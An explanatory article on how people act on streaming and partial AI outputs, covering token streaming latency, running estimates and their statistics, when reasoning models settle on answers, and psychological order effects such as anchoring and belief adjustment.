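# How people rely on partial and streaming outputs from AI systems

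## What partial outputs are and when acting on one is a mistake

A partial output is anything an AI system shows before its result is complete. A chatbot's reply appears a few words at a time, and a live caption changes while the speaker is still talking. A coding agent, which carries out a programming task in many steps on its own, shows those steps long before it finishes. People act on these partial outputs, for example by copying the first line of an answer or cancelling a job that is plainly going wrong. This often saves time, but occasionally the finished result contradicts the part they acted on, and they would have done better to wait.

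Most studies of how people rely on AI advice have used advice that was already complete, and few record what people do while AI output is still arriving. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related settings: charts that load gradually, experiments in which people judge evidence piece by piece, and live captions. These findings may not apply to chatbots.

### How a reply reaches the screen

Most chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *Eloquent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a prompt leads to text on the user's screen. The prompt travels to a data centre, where software splits it into tokens (words or parts of words). The model processes all of these in parallel, a phase engineers call prefill. Then it generates one token, appends it to the text so far, and uses the longer text to generate the next, until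 it produces a token that marks the end. The server immediately sends each token, or small group of tokens, to the user's device, which displays them in order.

When the first sentence of a reply appears on the screen, the model has not finished the reply. It generates the later text with that sentence as part of its input, and the later text may still contradict it.

Streaming, or showing output piece by piece, is a design choice. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming responses*, the company's servers by default generate the entire output before sending it. A developer who turns streaming on can start printing or processing the beginning while the model generates the rest.

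Engineers time the process with two main measures. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the reply. Generation speed is the number of tokens per second after that. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving Engines* (2026) gives the usual formulas. If $s$ is the moment of sending and $c_0$ to $c_{n-1}$ are the arrival times of the $n$ tokens, the time to first token is $c_0 - s$ and the average time per token is $(c_{n-1} - c_0)/(n-1)$. Take a reply of 301 tokens whose first token arrives after 2 seconds and whose last arrives after 32. The time to first token is 2 seconds, and each later token takes 0.1 seconds, or ten tokens a second. (Definitions differ. Since November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* has counted the initial wait as part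 of output speed, which would put the same reply at about 9.4 tokens a second.)

The first delay includes queue time, network time and prefill, so it grows with the length of the prompt. Epoch AI's *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude* reports fitted delays for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol of 1.32 seconds for a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.43 seconds for one of about 850,000.

AI systems can generate text faster than people read it. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) puts typical reading speed at about six tokens a second, and Li and colleagues put GPT-4's generation speed at around ten in 2024. If a system produces 600 tokens at 60 a second, the reply is complete after ten seconds, but a person reading at six tokens a second needs 100 seconds to finish it. Someone who acts after the first paragraph may therefore have read only part of a complete output.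 In that case, the remedy is to read the rest rather than wait for the system.

Pauses are a poor guide to what the model is doing. Li and colleagues walked around outside an office with a laptop on a phone's hotspot and recorded when OpenAI's tokens arrived. In one session, nothing new appeared for almost five seconds. Later tokens kept reaching the laptop, but it could not display them until the network had resent some lost ones. Someone watching might have thought the model was hesitating or had finished its answer.

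Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, so the first token may belong to the reasoning. Artificial Analysis therefore reports a separate time to first answer token, and *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) adds the time to the first token that the user can see. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) separately records when the first reasoning, the first answer text and the first fragment of a tool call appear. A tool call is a request from the model to use outside software such as a search engine. These distinctions matter in a study of human behaviour because a person who stops reading five seconds after the first token may not have seen any of the answer.

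### Four kinds of partial output

The simplest kind of partial output is append-only text, which grows without changing what is already on the screen. Later sentences can still change the advice. If someone asks a chatbot whether a cream sauce will freeze well, the first sentence might read "Yes, for up to two months", and the fourth might warn that sauces with a lot of cream tend to split.

With revisable output, the system may change or remove what it has already displayed. In live captions, for example, "we need fifty chairs" may change to "we need fifteen chairs" a second later, once the speech recogniser has processed more of the sentence. A viewer who looks away before the correction is left with the wrong number and doesn't know the caption changed.

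Running estimates are figures computed from the data processed so far, like a candidate's share of the vote with a fifth of the ballots counted. An AI system working through 10,000 customer reviews might show 62 percent positive after the first thousand and 55 percent at the end. The early figure was correct for the first thousand reviews, but a reader who treats it as the result for all 10,000 is making a mistake.

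Visible reasoning and agent steps show work on the way to a result. In an example from *Streaming messages*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The reasoning arrives a line at a time and reaches 21 before the answer begins, so anyone following along has the answer early. However, the reasoning they see may be only a condensed summary, and developers can switch the display off. Agent steps look much the same on the screen. For example, a coding assistant lists three files it has edited and reports that it is now running the tests. If later text contradicts a sentence, anyone who ignored that sentence is unaffected, but an agent step may already have changed something in the world, such as by sending an email that can't be unsent.

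Real products mix these kinds of partial output. OpenAI warns developers that partial text can be harder to check for harmful content, and its moderation scores arrive only after the full output is available. If an application displays text immediately and deletes it when a bad score comes back, append-only text has become revisable. Some streams also break off before the output is complete. Anthropic notes that errors can occur mid-stream, for example when its servers are overloaded.

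### Trust, reliance and acting early

Trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) takes this definition from the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See. Reliance is what the person does with the output, such as accepting, copying or acting on it. Overreliance means accepting or acting on output that is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) pairs it with under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

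Early reliance means acting on a partial output before the final one is available. It need not involve an error, because the early part may well be right. It is harmful when it leaves the person worse off than waiting would have. Over-reliance can happen without early reliance, as when someone reads a finished but false answer in full and then follows it.

How much people trust a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment on automated decision aids, rather than streamed text, in which people rated some aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Raees and Papangelis also point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

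Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, which cannot show early reliance. The trust survey in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) is typical. People rate six statements, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI", on a seven-point scale. Someone who read every reply to the end and someone who always copied the first sentence and closed the window could get identical scores, because no item covers when they acted or how much of the output they had seen. A separate question in the same study covers how people used the AI, with options such as looking at its suggestion first and then verifying it. The answers show the order of looking and checking, but not whether the suggestion was complete at the time.

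Trust scores have some value. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that a three-item version of a common trust scale predicted people's intention to rely on a system. But that intention doesn't show when they would act on the system's output.

Behavioural measures can also miss early reliance. A popular one, weight of advice, records how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice. If someone guesses 200, receives advice of 240 and settles on 230, the weight is 0.75. It would be the same whether they decided halfway through the advice or after reading all of it. For real conversations, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify what users wrote next after 368,644 chatbot replies that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users visibly checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the replies. The other 71.3 percent were "accepted"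 only in the sense that users carried on without visible objection. The data cover only what users wrote after each reply, so they don't show what people did while the text was arriving.

To detect early reliance, researchers have to log when the person acted and when the output was complete. To show that acting early was harmful, they also have to estimate how the same person would have fared by waiting.

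### When to act and when to wait

Suppose an office worker asks an AI system which of two suppliers will be cheaper over the coming year. The first paragraph of the answer names the first supplier, but the system needs three more minutes to work through delivery charges. The worker can start on the order now or wait.

Let $q$ be the chance that the final output reverses the early one, $L$ the loss from having acted on an answer that is later reversed, and $c$ the loss from waiting. Acting now leads to an average loss of $qL$, while waiting always leads to a loss of $c$. Waiting is therefore better when $qL$ is greater than $c$.

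Say a reversal would mean 60 minutes of rework, and waiting costs the full 3 minutes. If 8 percent of such answers reverse, acting now costs 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average. That is more than 3, so the worker should wait. If only 2 percent reverse, acting costs 1.2 minutes on average, and the worker should go ahead. The break-even point is $c/L$, here 5 percent. (These figures are illustrative. Real values of $q$ have to come from measurement, and people rarely know them.)

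The rule is based on the odds, so a good decision can still end badly. Across 100 requests, each with a 2 percent chance of reversal, a worker who always acts at once loses about 120 minutes to rework, while one who always waits loses 300 minutes. The two early decisions that are reversed each lead to an hour of rework, and both still count as harmful early reliance. To eliminate every such case, a designer would have to make everyone wait, which would waste more time than it saved.

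Both $L$ and $c$ depend partly on what the person does. If the worker drafts the order but does not send it, a reversal might take five minutes to fix instead of sixty, so even with an 8 percent chance of reversal, the expected loss is only 0.4 minutes. If the worker has other work to do, waiting wastes very little time.

Early reliance is often plain good sense for another reason, which is that it lets people stop or correct a mistaken request. A user who asked for a summary of the wrong document can tell from the first line, and gains nothing by watching the rest arrive. Some products now build on this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, describes a feature in ChatGPT that outlines the planned work on longer requests, so that the user can redirect it mid-response without starting over. People do step in while agents are working, too, although the published accounts of how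 often differ in emphasis. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, summarising a study by Anthropic of its own coding agent, reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps yet interrupt more often during complex tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the same study as showing that they do not intervene much more often. (With an agent the comparison also needs another term, because its next step may do damage while the person waits.)

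The rule assumes that the final output is more reliable. That is reasonable when the final output draws on more data or more work, but later text can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Let $r$ be the chance that the final answer is right when the two disagree. For simplicity, assume that the early answer is right in the remaining cases, and that acting on either wrong answer causes a loss of $L$. The expected loss from disagreements is then $qrL$ for acting early, while the expected loss for waiting is $c + q(1-r)L$, including the loss $c$ from the delay. Waiting is better only when $q(2r-1)L$ is greater than $c$.

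If $r$ is 1, this is the original rule. If $r$ is 0.75, the worker facing an 8 percent chance of reversal should compare 0.08 × 0.5 × 60 = 2.4 minutes with 3, and so should act instead of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile in this example only if the final answer is right in more than about 81 percent of reversals. At 50 percent or below, waiting just to follow the final answer is never worthwhile, however short the wait. The final answer may still be useful as a warning, since a reversal means that at least one of the two answers is wrong, which is a reason to check the suppliers' price lists before spending an hour on the order.

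## How well an early result predicts the final one

The rule for acting early depends on $q$, the chance that the final output reverses the early one. For a running estimate, sampling theory gives a rough idea of how far the figure is likely to move, as long as the data arrive in random order. No such formula exists for text, so researchers interrupt a reasoning model partway through, make it answer, and check how often that answer matches its final one. These experiments don't measure how people use the early answers.

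### The margin of error in a running estimate

Suppose a team is putting an AI system through a test of 1,000 items. After 100 items, 12 have failed, so the display reads 12 percent. If those 100 are a random draw from the 1,000, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the displayed figure and the final one) is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

where $p$ is the share that has failed so far, $n$ is the number of finished items and $N$ is the total. The first factor is the error for an endless supply of items. The second corrects for the finite set, and it falls to zero when every item is done, because nothing is left to estimate.

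Here the first factor is 3.2 percentage points and the second is 0.95, which makes the standard error about 3.1 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 6 to 18 percent. If the failure rate is still 12 percent after 500 items, the factors are 1.45 points and 0.71, and the interval runs from about 10 to 14 percent.

Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. A team that would cancel the launch only at a failure rate of 25 percent can go ahead after 100 items. If the limit is 13 percent, even 500 items are too few to decide. Later items also add less precision than earlier ones. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items, ignoring the finite population correction.

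### When the easy cases finish first

All of this assumes that the finished items are a random sample of all the items, but often they aren't, because quick tasks finish first and may also be easier.

Suppose the 1,000 items are 800 short tasks, of which 5 percent fail, and 200 long ones, of which 40 percent fail. If the short tasks finish first, the display shows a failure rate of 5 percent after 400 tasks, with an interval of about 3 to 7 percent. After 800 tasks it still shows 5 percent, and the interval has narrowed to between 4.3 and 5.7 percent. The long tasks then add 80 failures to the 40 from the short tasks, which raises the final rate to 12 percent.

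The extra data made the displayed estimate more precise but no more accurate. A random sample of 100 tasks would typically have given an interval of about 6 to 18 percent, which does contain the right answer.

A cruder calculation gives bounds that hold whatever order the tasks run in. If 40 of the first 800 tasks in a 1,000-task run fail, the final count must lie between 40 failures (if every remaining task succeeds) and 240 (if every one fails), or between 4 and 24 percent. With 20 failures in the first 400 tasks, the range is 2 to 62 percent. These ranges are too wide to be much use early on, but they show how much the narrow interval depends on assuming a random order.

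Shuffling the queue doesn't solve the problem if many tasks run at once, because the short ones still finish first. The team could instead pick 100 tasks at random and report the figure only when all 100 are done. Or it could estimate each group separately and weight the results by size, which here gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 percent. The second method requires some finished long tasks. Data cleaning has a similar problem, because missing values may look random at first and turn out to be systematic once more data is in (Turkay, Strobelt and colleagues, 2018, *Progressive Data Science*).

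The same effect has misled people about reasoning models. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) gave such models competition-style maths problems and made them answer every 512 tokens. Among the attempts still running, accuracy fell after about 2,000 tokens, as if further reasoning were making the answers worse. The researchers then tracked the same attempts between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), better answers on the attempts still running raised accuracy by 8.5 points. The change in the mix of remaining problems lowered it by 16.8 points, because the attempts that had finished early were disproportionately correct. For a larger model, better answers added 20.0 points and the changing mix subtracted 24.4.

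A scoreboard that counted only finished answers would have had the opposite bias. It would have started too high and fallen as results for the harder problems came in.

### Looking again and again

A constantly updating display also encourages people to check it often, and repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 10 percent, and a manager will halt its rollout as soon as the running figure differs from 10 percent by more than 1.96 standard errors. The chance of a false alarm is 5 percent with one check and about 14 percent with five evenly spaced checks.

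Five independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, would give a 23 percent chance of at least one. Checking the same results five times as they accumulate gives a lower chance, because each look reuses the data from the previous ones. In 1969, the statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated the chance as about 19 percent for ten looks and 25 percent for twenty. In an endless stream of data, someone who never stops looking will eventually get a false alarm. The figure at the moment of stopping also tends to be exaggerated, because people stop when it has strayed far enough to look like a real effect.

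If the manager knows in advance that there will be five looks, she can bring the overall chance back to 5 percent by using 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 at each look. This makes the intervals only 23 percent wider.

Usually nobody plans how often to glance at a screen. Always-valid intervals, which statisticians also call confidence sequences, deal with this case. An ordinary 95 percent interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. With an always-valid one, there is a 95 percent chance that every interval in the whole series contains it, so people can look as often as they like and stop for any reason. One version, which goes back to the work of Herbert Robbins around 1970, replaces the multiplier 1.96 with

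$$\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{1}{u}\right)\left(\ln(1+u)+2\ln 20\right)}, \qquad u = \frac{n}{m}$$

where $m$ is a constant the team sets beforehand to decide at what sample size the interval should be tightest. (The formula is exact for normally distributed data with a known spread and approximate for a failure rate.) The multiplier is smallest when $u$ is about 8.2. There it equals 3.03, so the interval is 55 percent wider than an ordinary one. With ten times as many items it is 66 percent wider, and with a tenth as many it is nearly twice as wide.

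In the test with 12 failures out of 100, an always-valid interval tuned for that point would run from about 2 to 22 percent instead of 6 to 18. The team would need about 2.4 times as many items to get back to the original width. That is too many for a quick test, but perhaps not for a dashboard that several people watch all day.

Always-valid intervals don't protect against a biased order. When the short tasks finish first, an interval tuned for 400 tasks would run from about 2 to 8 percent, and the final result of 12 percent would lie outside it.

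### When a reasoning model settles on its answer

Researchers have to measure directly how well a model's early answer predicts its final one, because partial text is not a sample of known size. They usually cut off the model's reasoning at some point, add a phrase such as "Final answer:", and record what the model produces. The original reasoning then continues, unaffected by the interruption.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example. Two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old the second will be in ten years. The correct answer is 109. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reasoned for 1,060 tokens. It answered 99 when interrupted after 0 and 128 tokens, 112 after 256, 119 after 384, and 109 after 512, 768 and 1,024. Acting on its answer in the first third would have been a mistake, but waiting past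 the halfway point would not have improved the answer.

How soon a model's answer stops changing depends heavily on the task. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) interrupted a 32-billion-parameter model after every sentence and recorded the point after which its answer stayed the same. They also tried stopping the model once several consecutive answers matched.

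| Task | Where the answer most often settled (share of reasoning) | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy when stopped on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (NaturalQuestions) | near 0 | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | about 0.8 | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| Competition-style maths (MATH-500) | about 0.8 | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | about 0.9 | 33.3% | 14.1% |
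| Hard competition maths (AIME 2024) | about 0.9 | 73.3% | 13.3% |

On factual questions, the reasoning made little difference, and stopping it early helped slightly. On the hardest maths problems, the model was usually right when it finished reasoning but usually wrong when it was stopped once its answers agreed.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar divide in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tested three ways of predicting each model's final answer to multiple-choice questions: forcing an early answer, reading the model's internal activity, and having another language model read the reasoning so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods were highly accurate from the start, while the language model reading the reasoning could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA, all three began with low accuracy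 and improved gradually.

When a person watches a model reason through an easy question, the final answer may already be fixed while the text still looks like deliberation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple statistical probe of a model's internal activity could identify its final answer before the model had written any reasoning.

When a problem has several acceptable solutions, though, models take longer to settle on one. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found that median commitment to the final solution reached 90 percent between 40 and 80 percent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and the problem setting. Commitment jumped by 11 points in one model and 44 in another when the model first wrote down a trial answer.

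These trial answers matter because they are the early answers people can see. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 reasoning texts from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems and located every trial answer the models wrote unprompted. In over 90 percent of consecutive pairs, both answers were right or the same wrong answer was repeated. In most models, under 2 percent of pairs went from wrong to right. The text after the first trial answer used between 16.8 and 47.8 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

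If a model writes "that gives 12" halfway through its reasoning on a maths problem, 12 is very likely to be the final answer. But the 90 percent figure is probably somewhat too high, because Kang and colleagues found that models rechecked their answers more often on easy problems, so easy problems contribute more of the pairs. The gains of 1.4 to 3.5 points are net figures, so they don't include corrections that new mistakes cancelled out.

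According to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), when a model's first reasoning step points to a wrong answer, its final answer is also likely to be wrong. Waiting for the model to correct itself may then be a waste of time.

### Right answers that turn wrong

People have less reason to wait for the final answer if further reasoning can turn a good answer into a bad one. Estimates of how often this happens range from about 3 percent to 33 percent.

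The low figure comes from Zhou, Rong and Lin. They chose 379 points at which their smaller model had a correct answer, without looking at how each attempt ended, and let the model continue four times from each. Accuracy dropped by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the right answer in 348 of the 379 cases, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Across six models, usually between 2 and 4 percent of attempts were right early and wrong at the end.

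Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *Thinking Past the Answer*. Two language-only models each reached a right answer but finished with a wrong one on 20 to 22 percent of GPQA questions and 33 percent of AIME 2025 questions. On tests that combined images and text, the rate was about 4 percent for one model on questions about diagrams and about 23 percent for another on visual maths problems.

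The two teams counted different things. Caldarella and colleagues asked for an answer before the first line of reasoning and after every line, and counted the answer as reached if any response was correct. One model's texts on AIME averaged 372 lines, so a right answer had hundreds of chances to appear briefly. Zhou, Rong and Lin asked only every 512 tokens, which gave each attempt about four chances to qualify. When they asked more often on a matched set of 240 attempts, the number of lost answers rose from five to seven.

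Luck can't explain the whole gap, because Caldarella and colleagues found more losses on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, where lucky guesses should be more common. They also used harder problems and different models. The lower figure is the better guide to what happens after a model has held a right answer at a routine check, at least on maths. The higher one shows that a right answer may appear without the model settling on it.

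In a third study, *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result: beyond about 7,000 tokens on AIME problems, more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Their evidence is hard to accept as it stands. They say they counted all the changes from each budget up to 16,000 tokens. That count cannot grow as the starting point moves later, yet the number of right-to-wrong changes rises from 31 (starting at 1,000 tokens) to 83 (starting at 16,000). Accuracy also falls by only 0.9 points after its peak, which is about half a problem out of 60.

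Early answers can also understate how accurate the final ones will be. Zhou, Rong and Lin chose 90 points where the model had the right answer and inserted a one-sentence false hint that it had made an error and the answer was a different number. The model was right only 32.2 percent of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6 percent of the time when allowed to continue, about the same as without the hint.

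### Answer first or reasoning first

Readers can act immediately on a reply that opens with its answer. But unless the model has already produced hidden reasoning, it generates that answer with no written reasoning to draw on.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that made it work through the situation first, the model was right in all 20 trials. With two versions of a much longer prompt that encouraged it to lead with its point, it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then contradicted this by correctly explaining that the car needed to be at the car wash. The experiment used only one question, and the prompts differed in many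 other ways.

Better-controlled comparisons give mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested three models on survey questions about affordable housing, though these questions have no right answers. When the models chose first and explained afterwards, their choices matched the ones they made without explaining in 96.4, 79.4 and 98.6 percent of cases. Explaining first shifted Gemma's choices far more, while Qwen stayed more consistent. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) used questions about images. In one worked example, the order of answer and explanation could change LLaVA's predictions but made no difference to another model's.

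Models aren't always more accurate when they reason before answering. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found significant differences for GPT-4 on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of answering first, and none for Gemini 1.5. The tasks involved finding evidence in a document, where a long chain of steps may add little, and both models are now old.

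It matters more to a reader whether the model reasoned before starting the visible answer. If it did, the first line the reader sees comes after most of the reasoning. Otherwise, that line is closer to the 99 in the problem about ages.

### Why a steady display can still be wrong

People rarely know how far a partial result is from the final one, so they tend to look for signs that it has stopped changing. A progressive visualization is a chart that updates as the computer processes more data, and it typically passes through three stages. In the noisy stage, bars change size and order, and rare categories may be missing. In the maturing stage, the large features are stable and only details change. In the definitive stage, the remaining data can't change anything that matters to the viewer. A chart may reach this stage before all the data is processed. For example, if one option leads another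 by 150 votes and only 100 are left to count, their order is settled.

A chart of partial results can look as steady as a chart of final ones. This is partly because each new result moves the failure rate less as the count grows, whether or not the rate is close to its final value. When the rate is 5 percent, one more failure raises it by 0.94 percentage points after 100 tasks but by only 0.12 after 800. In the example with the short tasks, the rate was steadiest just before it started to climb from 5 to 12 percent.

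Designers also make displays steadier on purpose. *ParcoursVis* (Assor, Sereno and Fekete, 2026) describes a chart of the treatments that millions of patients have gone through, based on medical records, not AI output. The chart quickly shows an approximate result and updates it about once a second. To reduce flicker, the software keeps the boxes in their existing order until their difference in size passes a threshold. This makes the chart easier to read and, by the team's measurements, improves convergence. However, an unchanged order may only mean that the difference is still below the threshold.

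Early results are also less reliable for small groups. Assor and colleagues mention treatment sequences that only about 3,000 patients in a database of millions had followed. If the database held 10 million patients, the first 10,000 records in random order would include about three of those 3,000. The main branches of the chart could be steady long before there was enough data to say much about that group.

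A stable early answer is also an unreliable guide to the final answer in text. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) took 1,500 reasoning texts on maths problems and asked for an answer every 64 tokens. They noted the first time three answers in a row agreed without any hedging words such as "wait". That answer was right in 50.5 percent of cases, compared with 90.7 percent for the final answers. On one problem, the model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. In 736 of the 1,500 texts, the model at some point gave a stable answer that it later dropped, and 84.2 percent of those texts still ended with the correct answer.

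This seems to clash with the finding that models rarely change a candidate answer, but Kang and colleagues looked at answers the models gave unprompted, while Mo and colleagues made the models answer when they might not have reached an answer yet. When Mo and colleagues reworded the request at the same point in the text, the answer changed 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16 percent of the time in the final third, because early on the model was giving an answer only to satisfy the request. Repeating the request doesn't provide independent evidence either, since each answer draws on mostly the same text as the one before.

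Requiring more matching answers in a row before stopping helps up to a point. When 12 were required, 10.6 percent of stops gave an answer that the model later abandoned. The rate was 7.0 percent with 24 and 7.2 percent with 30, and at 30, stopping early saved only 8 percent of the tokens.

These results supply rough values for the rule about waiting. Of the 216 abandoned answers in the 12-answer version, 155 were wrong answers that the model later corrected, 16 were right answers that it later lost, and 45 gave way to another wrong answer. So $q$ is 10.6 percent, and the final answer was right in 72 percent of reversals. Waiting prevents a net 139 errors for every 216 reversals, or about 6.8 per 100 stops. If a mistake costs 60 minutes, it is worth waiting up to about four minutes. (That holds for maths problems of this kind. A choice between suppliers could have quite different odds.)

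A model's confidence may be a better signal than repeated answers. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 stopping rules based on agreement, and none met their standards for both accuracy and token savings. A method called DEER, which stops when the model assigns a high probability to a trial answer at a natural break in its reasoning, met both standards. At a 28 percent saving in tokens, DEER lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 6.0 for the best agreement rule. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) also reports that probes of a model's internal activity gave well-calibrated estimates of whether an intermediate answer was correct. People watching a chatbot don't normally see either signal.

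Even a good signal needs to be checked on the task where it will be used. Dong and colleagues tuned stopping rules so that at most 5 percent of all questions would be ones that full reasoning gets right but the early answer gets wrong. When they applied the rules to a different benchmark, the share exceeded 5 percent in 18 of 44 pairings. Retuning on the new benchmark brought it back under the limit in every pairing, but required a new set of questions with known answers.

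## How people weigh evidence that arrives piece by piece

Someone who watches a failure rate climb from 5 to 12 percent may judge the system differently from someone who sees only the 12 percent. Psychologists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly with criminal cases, sports scores and vote counts. People sometimes give too much weight to the earliest evidence (primacy) and sometimes to the latest (recency), and theories differ on which to expect. The main experiments did not use AI output, and in most of them people had seen all the evidence by the time they gave their final judgement.

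### Anchoring on an early number

Anchoring means that a judgement stays too close to a value seen earlier. In the best-known experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations member countries that were African was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. This 20-point difference was about 36 percent of the 55-point difference between the numbers on the wheel.

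Another experiment in the same paper used something closer to a partial result. Students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. After three numbers, the running product is 336 in the first case and 6 in the second. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512, and the correct answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have worked out the first few steps and then extrapolated too little, so the group with the smaller running product gave the smaller estimate.

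Partial AI output differs from the wheel because it carries information. In the example of the customer reviews, 62 percent was the best available guess for the total if the first thousand were a random sample. Anchoring is a problem only if the reader's estimate stays too close to 62 after the figure on the screen has moved to 55. To detect this, a researcher needs two groups who see the same final figure after different early ones. If people who saw 62 and then 55 remember the result as 57, while people who saw 48 and then 55 remember it as 53, the early figures have left a mark. (Researchers have run tests of roughly this kind with charts that load gradually.)

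Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have seen and adjust it, but stop too soon. This explanation fits cases where people supply the starting point themselves. For example, many Americans asked when George Washington became president start from 1776, the year of independence, and move forward until they reach a year that seems plausible. If the explanation is right, people with more time and motivation should move further from the starting point.

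The psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed instead that the comparison brings certain facts to mind. People who consider whether the share could be 65 percent think of reasons it might be high, and those reasons are still fresh when they make their own estimate. If so, extra time wouldn't help much, but deliberately looking for reasons the number might be wrong would.

People may also take the number as a hint because they assume it was shown to them for a reason. That assumption makes far more sense for an AI system's first estimate than for a number from a wheel of fortune. These accounts are compatible. In their review of explanations of primacy, Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) note that several mechanisms may contribute to the same effect.

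### A formula for changing one's mind

Anchoring suggests that early figures carry too much weight. The belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992, also has people start from an existing belief and adjust it, but it often predicts the opposite. For someone judging whether a claim is true, the model is

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k s_k$$

where $S_k$ is the strength of the belief after $k$ items of evidence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and $s_k$ is the strength of the latest item, from −1 to +1. The weight $w_k$ depends on what the person already believes:

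$$w_k = \begin{cases} \beta\,(1-S_{k-1}) & \text{if } s_k > 0 \\ \alpha\, S_{k-1} & \text{if } s_k < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ is the person's sensitivity to positive evidence and $\alpha$ their sensitivity to negative evidence. As Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, a stronger belief loses more to negative information and gains less from positive information.

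Suppose an editor checking an AI-written summary starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is reliable. One paragraph matches the source exactly, which counts as +0.6, and another contains an invented figure, which counts as −0.6. Her sensitivities to positive and negative evidence are both 0.5. If she reads the accurate paragraph first, her belief rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.15, to 0.65. The invented figure then lowers it by 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.6, or 0.195, to 0.455. If she reads the invented figure first, her belief falls to 0.35 and then rises by 0.195 to 0.545.

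In both cases, her final belief leans toward the later paragraph. In probability theory, two independent, equally strong pieces of evidence that point in opposite directions cancel out, so she should have ended at 0.5 either way. In the model, the later item has more influence because the earlier one has already moved her belief in the opposite direction.

The two orders differ by 0.09, the product of the two items' impacts (0.3 × 0.3), wherever the editor starts. With strengths of 0.2 instead of 0.6, they would differ by only 0.01. So recency should be strongest when two powerful pieces of evidence conflict. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this pattern. Recency appeared when the evidence was inconsistent, and it grew as the items moved further apart in value. It persisted after participants received training meant to help them understand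 the task.

When all the evidence points the same way, the model predicts that order won't matter. Each positive item removes a fixed proportion of the remaining doubt. An item of strength 0.6 removes 30 percent and one of strength 0.2 removes 10 percent, so a starting doubt of 0.5 shrinks to 0.315 in either order.

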